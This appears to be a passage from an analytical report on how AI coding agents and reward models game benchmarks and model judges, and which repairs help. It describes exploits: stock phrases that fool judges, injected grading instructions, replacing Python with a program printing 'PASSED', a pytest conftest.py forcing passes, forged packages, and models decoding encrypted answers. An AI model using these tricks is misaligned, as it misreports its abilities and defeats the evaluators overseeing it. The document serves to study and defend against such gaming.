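The other case began by accident, in a training run described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A model was learning to answer reasoning questions, and a Qwen judge compared each answer with a reference solution. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, until they were only stock phrases that normally introduce a solution, and the judge kept marking them correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, a single phrase eventually made up 94.26% of the outputs.

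The researchers then gave a range of judges ten near-empty answers, including single punctuation marks, to questions from five maths and general reasoning datasets. A sound judge would have rejected all of them.

| Judge | Accepted on average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
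| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes this weakness to judges solving the question themselves instead of grading the answer. That explanation fits the result on school arithmetic, where Qwen2.5 72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the answer and the reference solution. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts helped on some datasets but made things worse on others.

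Retraining the judge worked better. The team took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained judge, Master-RM, is in the last row of the table. It agreed with human graders on ordinary answers about as well as GPT-4o did.

New strings could still fool other judges. Gupta and Joshi report that a later automatic search found strings that judges accepted more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat this result as an upper bound because more realistic additions succeeded much less often.

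Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first from the flaw's "exposure":

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. It uses trick A in 4% of them, and the judge accepts A 30% of the time, so A earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. It uses trick B in 0.5% of them, and the judge accepts B 90% of the time, so B earns about 1.2. Training should pick up A first, even though B fools the judge more reliably. In the main experiments, 12 of 36 training runs ended in exploitation. The trick with the highest exposure, meaning the most undeserved rewards per step, came first in all 12, while the trick with the highest acceptance rate came first in six.

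Exploitation occurred only on hard questions, where a lone accepted trick stands out most in GRPO's comparison between attempts.

Lyu and colleagues had to train the small model on examples of the tricks. Before that, only 19 of its 174,760 answers had used any of the 14 tricks, and runs without those examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Qwen3.6-35B, one of the newer judges they tested, accepted essentially only one of the 14. Near-empty answers therefore seem less dangerous than they did in 2025, at least with that judge and the known tricks.

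### Instructions hidden in a submission

A model judge usually receives its instructions and the submission as one text, so it may follow an instruction in the submission, such as one in a code comment, as though the benchmark's designer had written it. This is called prompt injection, and Wang and colleagues include it in BenchJack's list of recurring benchmark flaws.

Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Trick Your AI TA*, tested this on code. They took incorrect student programs and added text designed to raise the grade, using more than 20 techniques that left the programs' behaviour unchanged. Six models graded about 25,000 altered submissions. Some models were much easier to fool than others, and the most effective technique succeeded up to 97% of the time against one model.

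The study counts an attack as successful if it raises the grade more than 15% above what the rubric justifies. That increase wouldn't always turn a fail into a pass. Most of the models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

Using several different judges makes these attacks less likely to succeed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested mostly older models, found that the strongest attack succeeded against single judges up to 73.8% of the time. Its success rate fell to 26.8% against a panel of five models and 19.3% against a panel of seven.

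These attacks were all deliberate experiments. They show that hidden text can change a grade for code, but not that anyone has used it to raise a published benchmark score.

### When a judge selects or trains code

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had an agent make 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified and trained a judge to pick the best attempt without running any code. The agent's normal score was 34.4%, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct on 64.4% of the tasks. The judge picked a correct attempt on about 43%.

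The judge was useful, but it missed many correct patches among the candidates. Jain and colleagues found that it could give the agent's written reasoning too much weight relative to the patch itself. Choosing patches with model-written tests also levelled off at around 43%, while combining the tests with the judge reached 51%.

The clearest example from training involves web pages. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* compared judges that read the code and looked at screenshots with one that also scored recordings of the page in use. To make the recordings, software clicked, scrolled and filled in forms in a real browser.

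Models trained with the static judges wrote longer and longer CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour, because those judges gave longer code higher scores. Models trained with the interactive judge kept their code at a stable length and had higher test scores.

In an earlier check by the Qwen Team, a static judge also ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human graders did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But those models had not been trained to raise the judge's scores. A judge that ranks finished work well can still be a poor training reward, because training produces answers unlike the ones used to check the judge.

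A judge that looks for cheating can have a similar effect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that when training penalised code that a judge flagged, the share of cheating solutions with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. These explanations were only very weakly associated with the judge's mistakes, so they may not be why the judge missed the cheating.

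Outside code, models have learned to praise their own answers. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that a model in training began adding statements that its answer met every requirement, which misled the judge checking the answer against a rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a trained model's average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when the judge was told to give no credit for such claims alone. The new instructions also required the judge to quote evidence for each point, so part of the fall may come from stricter grading.

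Rubrics can also reward length without anyone intending it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which 90.2% of a rubric's weight went to things an answer should include. Training made the answers more complete but less concise and less accurate. The rubric judge preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. As with the ever-longer web code, adding material can satisfy another checklist item and rarely loses points.

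Improving a judge can go wrong in this way too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for rating code quality from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the software kept whichever version came closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the whole rubric. The judge then returned no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 everywhere. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty instructions.

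### A preference for certain coding styles

The best evidence that code judges are hard to manipulate comes from Faros AI, a company with a product to sell. *The effort halo* examines the judge that the company uses to compare coding models for its customers. For each task, one model explores the repository and writes a checklist. Another model then scores patches from 0 to 1 against that checklist, without running the code.

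Faros looked at the scores a model judge gave to patches that had passed none of a task's tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, one model solved only 16% of the tasks, but its failed patches averaged 0.86. Failed patches from a model that solved 33% had a lower average. Faros concludes that the judge favours some models' coding style whether or not the code works.

The harness also affected the scores. Failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 in one harness and 0.47 in another. Faros treats this as its strongest evidence because the model was the same, but a better harness could also produce failed patches that are closer to correct.

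Some of the "failed" patches may have been right, because Pro's tests reject a good deal of correct code. Faros found that about 1% of the high-scoring failures had a mechanical cause, such as a broken import, but it checked this on SWE-bench Verified, where it had full test logs.

Faros then tried to raise the scores of failed patches without fixing their logic. Neutral comments changed the average score by −0.009 and comments claiming that the patch was correct changed it by +0.003, neither distinguishable from zero. Adding logging, error handling and comments to 149 Python patches lowered their average by 0.05. Similar additions lowered the average by 0.07 in TypeScript and JavaScript and by 0.03 in Go, mainly because the checklist penalised changes outside the task's scope. Yet models whose code contained more logging and error handling tended to get inflated scores. Faros infers that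 the judge responds to the code's overall structure, but did not test this directly.

This seems to conflict with Moon's finding that a comment saying "correct code" made judges more lenient. Moon's judges gave a yes-or-no verdict on short programs, while Faros's judge had a task-specific checklist, which may well protect against simple self-praise.

It may not protect against text written for a particular judge. Plain persuasion also failed in the null-model study, where the attack worked only after the researchers exploited the judge's prompt. *ALIBI* (2026) found that comments tailored to the code consistently misled models looking for security flaws. In one *CodeCrash* example, GPT-4o worked through a program correctly, then gave the wrong answer because a comment said the code had no effect.

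Faros also did not test what happens when a model is trained on the judge's scores. Inserting a few lines can't easily give a patch another model's whole style, but training changes how a model writes everything. If the judge prefers a certain structure, a model trained on its scores could drift towards that structure without anyone adding a misleading comment.

In ordinary comparisons, the effect Faros measured matters only when models have similar scores. Its judge could reliably separate models whose scores differed by about 0.07, equivalent to roughly ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved. The style preference had no detectable effect when the judge chose between several patches for the same task, but it builds up when a model's scores are averaged over many tasks, as they are on a leaderboard.

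## Which repairs make scores harder to game

One way to stop answers from swaying a model judge is to give the judge little to decide. In Pigott's ExpertCrowd-SWE, judges affect the grade on only 10 of the 100 tasks and carry 0.85% of the total weight. The scores therefore reflect readability and design much less, and their reliability depends almost entirely on whether the tests are sound and whether an agent can get around them.

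Scale AI and Reflection AI tried to repair both in SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026. They repaired 391 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final audits flagged.

### Better instructions and tests

In one of those audits, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference fix. In the other, four combinations of model and harness attempted every task, and a judge decided whether the model or the task caused each failure. The second audit flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed, because an overly strict test can go unnoticed until a strong agent's sensible code fails it. The engineers checked every flag and dismissed those on 45 tasks.

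They required the instructions to state any new behaviour that the hidden tests check, but not how the reference fix achieves it. If the instructions and tests disagreed, they corrected the instructions or dropped the task, since loosening a test would change what the benchmark measures. For the task where the tests expected `Sample` instead of `Sample.app`, they added a sentence about removing the `.app` ending. Five systems then solved the task, which none had solved before.

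A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, wrote a solution from the edited instructions. The edit went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This "blind re-implementation" is good evidence that a programmer can pass by following the instructions, although another programmer's reasonable solution might still fail.

More than half of the repairs changed the grading setup. The old grader couldn't add its hidden tests if the agent had edited any of the same files, even when a correct solution required it. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way on the original benchmark and none on V2.

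V2 does less about tests that accept wrong code. The engineers added one check to one task and discarded 33 other tasks because their tests were too weak. The tests for one discarded task would have passed a cache that stored nothing. The audits looked for such gaps mainly by reading, whereas SWE-ABS exposed many in the original Pro by writing new tests. Some of V2's remaining tests probably still accept wrong code.

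ExpertCrowd-SWE tests its grader on prepared solutions. For 35 tasks, the grader must accept a correct alternative to the reference fix, and for 30 it must reject a cheating patch, such as one that edits the tests or special-cases their inputs. These checks cover only some of the tasks and only anticipated forms of cheating.

An even easier check is to submit empty answers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that did this on τ-bench's airline customer service tasks. It scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, because some requests were impossible and the grader counted an empty answer as a refusal. The team turned problems like this into a checklist for benchmark designers. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimation of performance by 33 percentage points.

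### Cutting off the internet and later history

Better tests don't stop an agent from copying the published fix. V2 removes later commits from the repository and lets the agent's machine connect only to the model. It also turns off web search tools that run on the AI developer's servers, because the machine's network restrictions wouldn't block them.

Other benchmarks restrict internet access less strictly. SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocks a list of websites, so a model can still find the fix on a site that isn't listed. Cursor allows access only to listed package registries, but those can also contain the fix. In one V2 run, Gemini disguised a request to a package source as traffic to the model, and the network blocked it.

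Scores usually fall when agents are isolated from the internet, partly because they lose tools that engineers use. Adams and colleagues didn't want to discourage agents from using GitHub to read the source code of software that a project relies on. In CAISI's evaluations, agents used the internet most often to install packages, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline, but allows package installation and access to certain websites in cybersecurity evaluations.

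An offline score measures how well an agent works from the repository alone, so it may understate how useful the agent would be with its normal tools. Testing offline still seems worthwhile for tasks taken from old public fixes, because the answers are on the internet. Jain makes the same distinction and says Cursor prefers benchmarks built from private code partly because agents can keep their usual tools. He also recommends that evaluators decide which behaviour they want to measure and describe their setup when they publish a score.

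Isolation can also lead to a different kind of cheating. When agents working on V2 couldn't download a package, they sometimes made a fake one.

### Grading in a clean copy

The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran its hidden tests in the same container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs) where the agent had just worked. It restored the test files but not the programs that ran them. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that replaced Python with a program that printed `PASSED`. The script received full marks without changing the project's code.

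V2 and *TensorBench* (2026) save the agent's code changes as a patch, apply it in a fresh container and run the tests there. This discards anything the agent changed outside the patch, including a fake copy of Python.

Grading solutions a second time in a clean container caught the fake packages. Gemini invented package records or altered stored packages on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also forged a package version. All of these solutions passed in the agent's own container and failed in the clean one. The agents may have faked the packages only to make the code run offline, but without the second grading the benchmark would have counted solutions that worked only in the agent's own container.

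The extra work is modest, mainly running the tests again. If the two gradings disagree, V2 runs two more in clean containers and takes the majority result of the three clean ones. A fresh container can also protect agents that don't cheat. In a separate experiment that graded solutions in the same environment where the agents had worked, 13 attempts failed because the agent had rebuilt a component with one version of Node, which runs JavaScript, and the grader used another. Grading in a clean container would probably have prevented these failures.

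Dan and colleagues acknowledge that regrading can't catch a forgery inside the patch, such as an imitation of a missing library. They search patches for signs of forgery, including large new folders that resemble another company's software. BenchJack's nine-line exploit for SWE-bench is also part of the patch. It adds a file called `conftest.py`, which the testing tool pytest loads automatically and whose code changes every result to a pass.

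*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader rebuilt the agent's project from scratch in a separate environment, but the submitted code included a setting that turned off the proof checker, so an invalid proof received full marks.

Zheng and colleagues also examined 419 attempts at reward hacking on 178 tasks to see which safeguards would have prevented them. A separate grading environment would have prevented the hack on 82% to 95% of the affected tasks, depending on whether the agent had read hidden files, altered the grader, added files or faked the score. Blocking internet access would have prevented only about 2%, because most of these exploits were local. No form of isolation helped when the grader treated a crash as a pass or its tests were too weak. The team worked this out from past runs, so the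 results don't show whether agents would have found other exploits.

### Repeatedly attacking and repairing a benchmark

BenchJack can help repair a benchmark as well as break it. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, BenchJack attacked a benchmark, a coding agent repaired the flaws BenchJack had used, and BenchJack attacked the benchmark again.

The first round of repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched for new ones, the share of tasks it could pass without solving them had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. After up to three rounds of repairs, that share had fallen from near 100% to under 10% on all four, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

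SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still very easy to game after their first repair. Wang and colleagues blame basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment. If the grader relies on a report that the agent's code can change, blocking one way of changing it leaves the others open. The designer has to move the grading somewhere the agent can't reach, or stop using that report to grade.

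The line between a repairable benchmark and a badly designed one isn't entirely clear. Wang and colleagues list poor isolation as a major flaw of SWE-Bench Pro, yet SWE-Bench Pro was one of the four benchmarks that repairs helped. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no exploit. A stronger attacker might still find one, and the repaired grader might now reject some honest solutions.

### New and private tasks

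None of these repairs stops a model from reproducing a fix it memorised in training. Dan and colleagues list memorisation as a limit of V2, since the projects' fixes were public before the models were released. To avoid this, a benchmark needs tasks whose solutions nobody has published.

DeepSWE has 113 such tasks from 91 repositories. According to Pigott, people wrote the tasks for the benchmark, the changes were never merged into the projects, and the tests are based on the task descriptions. Keeping the changes out of the projects removes the main source of memorised and retrieved fixes. The tests also avoid checking for one programmer's choices, which fits the low error rates that Datacurve reported for its own benchmark.

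But new tasks can have the same faults as old ones. *TestJack* found incomplete descriptions in DeepSWE, and the agents that Ludwig and colleagues tested still sometimes succeeded by taking shortcuts. Four of the best models scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE version 1.1, so the benchmark may also be losing its ability to separate the best models.

ExpertCrowd-SWE also uses original tasks, but keeps 76 of its 100 private. Engineers from Toptal, a freelance talent network, wrote changes for projects they knew well and were not allowed to use bugs already fixed in public. A comparison with nearly 500,000 records from 93 public datasets found no duplicates. In 80 of 3,495 runs, the solution scored zero for breaking a basic rule, such as the one against changing the project's own tests.

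Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The gap between these scores and the 99% scores on V2 doesn't measure how much memorisation inflates the V2 scores, because the creators chose tasks that current models found difficult and gave partial credit. Results can also differ between the two benchmarks with original tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was within a point of the leader on DeepSWE but 35 points behind on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Overfitting could explain this, but the benchmarks also differ in harnesses, scoring and choice of tasks.

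Original tasks are expensive, which keeps benchmarks small. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the choice of tasks gives each score a margin of error of 3.3 to 5.5 points, while differences between repeated runs add at most 1.9 points, so running the models more times would make the ranking only slightly more certain.

Another drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them. Researchers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and Pro by reading their tests and rerunning patches. ExpertCrowd-SWE has published 24 tasks with their graders, so others can inspect the method, but those tasks may now enter training data. The projects the tasks come from are also public, so models may already know the surrounding code.

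### Reviewing what the agent did

The trajectory often shows where a solution came from, which a test log doesn't. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving three language-model reviewers the full trajectory, the test result, the known solution and a list of cheats to look for, with examples. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much and had people correct them, which is safer than starting with reviewers that miss cheats.

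Terminal-Bench uses similar reviews to police its public leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* requires trajectories for all passing runs, has an agent check them, and gives zero for reward hacking. Developers can challenge the verdict. The update also describes two problems that better tests wouldn't have exposed. One harness contained encrypted solutions, and another came with the benchmark's tests, which its developer called an accident.

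Researchers disagree about how well model judges detect cheating. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared them with held-out tests, which the agent couldn't see. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were partial solutions that relied on patterns in the tests, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more partial solutions passed the held-out tests as well.

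On problems with clear descriptions, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known reward hack. But the study contained only 12 reward hacks, and the researchers reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged. The programs were also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that in *ImpossibleBench*, judges did much worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

Two judges can agree and both be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but each matched human reviewers on only 19 of 25 clear cases. The human-reviewed sample was small and focused on disagreements.

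For BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues asked a model to judge whether an agent had cheated, given the task, a record of the agent's actions and the result. The model was right only 36% of the time. Their own system also used records from the machine that ran the benchmark, such as which files reached the grader. It was right in 96% of the cases it decided, but left one case in eight undecided. Both would probably do better on an ordinary set of tasks, because the researchers had chosen ones where the verdict depended on evidence from the run. A full review cost $5 to $10 per run.

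An agent's account of its own work can also mislead model judges. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that some judges accepted the agent's justifications or classified deliberately degraded solutions as ordinary engineering faults. Unanimous false positives were rare, with all the judges flagging only 3.5% of the honest trajectories analysed.

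Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) tested a model judge on trajectories from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of reward hacks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the judge caught 71% of the hacks. If 20 of 1,000 runs were hacks, it would catch about 14 and wrongly flag 49 honest runs, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be false. A small trained classifier caught 83% of the hacks at the same false-alarm rate and cost about 10,000 times less, so it is useful for choosing which runs people should read.

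Model judges seem good enough to find suspicious runs, but not to settle every case alone. They work best on cheats that someone has already described, and a trajectory may show no sign that a model remembered the fix. Publishing trajectories lets others look for what the first review missed. CAISI, which had allowed internet access in its SWE-bench Verified runs, learned from other evaluators' published trajectories that they had run the benchmark offline.

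### Telling the agent what counts as cheating

Poolside tried adding a sentence to SWE-Bench Pro's instructions telling the agent not to cheat by using online solutions or copying from the project's history. In early tests on a version of its model that was especially prone to reward hacking, the sentence reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. Adams and colleagues still consider the rule useful because unclear instructions can no longer excuse a model's cheating, which makes a penalty fairer.

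The wording of instructions can make a big difference to how much a model cheats. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published one person's informal test of o3 on a task that rewarded copying an existing model instead of training a new one. Telling o3 that it couldn't copy the model made no difference, but warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the copying considerably.

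Rules can also forbid too much. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench used to prohibit looking up any further details of a security flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program and study it. The new instructions allow models to do this but forbid looking up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. Clearer rules reduced false alarms in CAISI's reviews. CAISI recommends enforcing every rule by discarding or failing runs that break it, because otherwise a model could score higher by ignoring the instructions.

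### Having people review the code

Human reviewers can catch faults that tests and model judges miss. METR's study of project maintainers shows how much human review can change a score. But the maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches, so a single reviewer's verdict is noisy.

Reading the patch also does little to expose a copied fix. The project's own programmers wrote the fix, so a reviewer who doesn't know the original would probably approve it. The reviewer would also need the trajectory, the record of the model's actions, to see that the fix was copied.

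Human review of solutions is also slow. If each patch took 15 minutes, reviewing one model's solutions to V2's 642 tasks would take about 160 hours, and every new model would need its own review. V2's engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks, and every later evaluation benefits from that work. So it makes sense for people to check all the tasks but only a sample of the solutions, including those that automatic reviews flag.

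The table gives a rough assessment of how well each repair blocks the main routes of gaming.

| Repair | Writing code only for the tests | Looking up the fix | Tampering with the grader | Remembering the fix | Swaying a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tests and instructions | Largely | No | No | Partly, by stating hidden requirements | Partly, if tests decide most of the grade |
| No internet or later history | No | Largely | No, and may encourage fake packages | No | No |
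| Grading in a clean copy | No | No | Largely, except inside the patch | No | No |
| New or private tasks | No | Largely | No | Largely, until solutions leak | No |
| Trajectory review | Partly | Largely | Partly | Rarely | Partly |
| Rules against cheating | Partly | Partly | Partly | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Human code review | Largely | Rarely | Partly, if visible in the patch | Rarely | Largely |

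## How repeated gaming has changed the way scores are read

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct faults in the original SWE-bench, and AI companies began routinely reporting their scores on it when they launched new models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped publishing its own scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were ready. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, less than five months later, after auditing Pro.

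OpenAI found faulty tasks in both benchmarks, and much stronger signs of contamination in Verified than in Pro. It didn't accuse any developer of cheating in either article, but its findings left readers unsure what the published scores had measured. The best models' pass rate on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and nobody could tell from the scores alone how much of that increase came from skill. In July, OpenAI asked for new benchmarks that experienced programmers would write specifically to test models, but it didn't name a replacement.

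The growing list of known faults partly reflects better detection, so it doesn't show that benchmarks have become worse. OpenAI notes that models can now inspect tasks, tests and failed attempts at a depth that used to be too expensive. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experience with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Once agents scored near the top, the researchers could look more closely at what the benchmark measured. They corrected it and added 19 tasks to test whether agents could also handle papers from other fields.

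### When cheating makes a result unusable

On 26 June 2026, between OpenAI's two announcements, METR (2026) published three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
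|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measure of what Sol can do. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes Sol couldn't have done those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

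Rogero describes other cases from 2026. In March, Anthropic reported that in two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. It tried and failed in sixteen other runs. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests that OpenAI had set them. Evaluators can no longer assume that answers will stay secret if they are encrypted or kept on someone else's server.

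### What developers and buyers do with scores

There seems to be no large survey of how much developers trust coding benchmark scores. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) has a chapter on whether developers trust AI, but that is a different question. A programmer might trust a tool after months of use and still ignore its benchmark results, or believe the results and still check every line the tool writes.

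The closest thing to a measurement is a set of interviews from September 2024, reported in *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). The 19 participants worked in research, product development and policy in the United States, and had either used AI benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. People in all three fields used benchmarks to compare models, but a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it accepted. One participant called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A software developer said they had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark.

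In a small set of interviews about AI benchmarks in general, academic researchers were more willing to treat a higher score as success in itself. People in product and policy jobs usually wanted more evidence, and many built their own tests. Their main complaint was that public benchmarks didn't resemble the work they needed done. They were already cautious before the scandals of 2026, so exposed gaming can't be the only reason people discount scores. Many of them would still be dissatisfied with a benchmark that nobody could game.

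*How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* (Orosz, 2026) reports that engineers at the smaller companies typically tried a tool for about two weeks and kept it if they liked it. Larger companies worried more about security, price and existing contracts. An engineering leader at one public company listed friends' recommendations and online discussion as ways to choose which tools to try, followed by at least two weeks of testing.

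Some companies tested AI code reviewers on their own code. A large financial technology company ran three on about 50 pull requests and scored about 450 of their comments. At the travel company WeTravel, five engineers rated about 100 comments on a scale from −3 to +3 and decided that none of the tools suited their code.

In Orosz's accounts of seven companies with 20 to 2,000 employees, nobody cites a public benchmark score as a reason for choosing a tool. The companies may distrust the scores, or they may have better evidence from using the tools. Their own measurements weren't always good either. One company made the number of lines of code its AI tool wrote its official measure, and its engineers objected.

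In Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), the developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz recommends using public scores to exclude weak models, then testing the rest on five to ten typical tasks to choose between them. Hardy's participants described a similar approach, but his advice doesn't show what most teams do. Ten tasks are also too few to show that one model is four points better than another, because if a model solves 80% of a company's tasks, its score on ten of them has a standard error of about 13 points. The test could still show that a model can't handle the company's code or costs three times as much as a rival.

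Commenters online have expressed much stronger distrust. OpenAI's February article prompted a thread titled *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One commenter thought it naive to expect large AI companies not to cheat, and another wanted companies to stop using benchmarks in marketing. Others suspected OpenAI's motives, and one asked whether its article was a response to a strong new model from DeepSeek. Several wondered how Claude models could be solving tasks that OpenAI had called almost impossible.

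Commenters on such a thread are not a representative sample, and some misunderstood the audit. One at first thought it had found a quarter of Verified's tasks to be wrong, when the figure was about one in six. Scores also still seem to influence decisions. Dan and colleagues write that developers widely report SWE-Bench Pro scores in model releases, and that practitioners use them to choose models and harnesses.

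### Why one exposed case discredits others

Readers usually can't tell an honest score from an inflated one, so finding one inflated score gives them reason to doubt the rest. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). The seller knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", but the buyer doesn't, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car, so it is less than a good one is worth. Some owners of good cars therefore don't sell, which lowers the average quality and the price, and more owners of good cars then leave the market.

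Suppose 40% of published benchmark scores are 10 points too high and the rest are accurate. A reader who can't tell which are which might subtract the average inflation, 4 points, from all of them. Now suppose two models each solve 70% of the tasks. If one developer reports 70% and the other games the benchmark and reports 80%, the reader will believe that the first model solves 66% and the second 76%.

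In general, if a share s of scores is inflated by b points,

reader's discount = s × b

An honest model looks s × b points worse than it is, and a gamed one looks (1 − s) × b points better.

Now suppose the reader had thought that only 10% of scores were inflated, and so subtracted 1 point from each. News of a cheating case raises that estimate to 40%, so the reader now subtracts 4 points from every developer's score, including that of a developer that blocked internet access and checked its trajectories. Gaming still adds 10 points for any developer that isn't caught, so the careful developer has less to gain from restraint.

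How many scores to doubt after a problem is found depends on what went wrong. SWE-bench's test environments contained later repository history, which could have affected the results of anyone who used those copies, so it was reasonable to doubt many developers' scores. Only one developer built the Terminal-Bench harness that had encrypted solutions inside it. That case is a good reason to inspect other harnesses, but weak evidence that they contain answers too.

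### Where the comparison with used cars breaks down

Many coding tools are monthly subscriptions, so a bad choice is easier to reverse than buying the wrong car. At the time of Orosz's article, Copilot cost one company $19 per developer per month. A small team misled by a score can find out in two weeks and switch. Larger companies adjust more slowly. One with 150 engineers approved no new tools for six months because its legal and IT departments couldn't agree on a process. Orosz also found that all the companies struggled to measure whether AI tools were helping, so even long use may not correct a wrong impression.

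Unlike Akerlof's sellers, who know which cars are lemons, a developer may not know that a score is inflated. In *Sol loves to cheat*, the programmer jumploops (2026) describes building a harness that reached 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, then discovering that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to cheat. Poolside was similarly surprised when its model suddenly improved on SWE-Bench Pro. An honest developer can therefore publish an inflated score by accident. This makes a developer's good reputation less reassuring, but checking trajectories could solve some of the problem even if developers become no more honest.

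A model can be good even if its score is inflated. Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting lost 9.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual when Cursor isolated it, the largest drop of any setting in that comparison, but it still came first.

Good developers still sell coding models even though readers doubt the scores. They are more likely to respond by abandoning the benchmark, as OpenAI did twice, or by turning to private tests, which Jain says Cursor prefers. If the loss of trust drives anything out of use, it will probably be public benchmarks, which outsiders can at least check.

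The argument also assumes that readers discount scores sensibly. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave in a simulated market. They paid 330 participants to judge loan applications, hotel reviews and images of possible skin cancer. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of these systems were low-quality "lemons".

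Some groups saw an accuracy label for each system. All the good systems had a high label, but so did a third of the lemons, which scored well in testing and failed in use. The label therefore worked like a benchmark score that overfitting could inflate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

P(good | high label) = (1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λ/3)

where λ is the share of lemons.

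| Lemons out of ten | Chance that a random system is good | Chance that a system with a high label is good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 40% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% |

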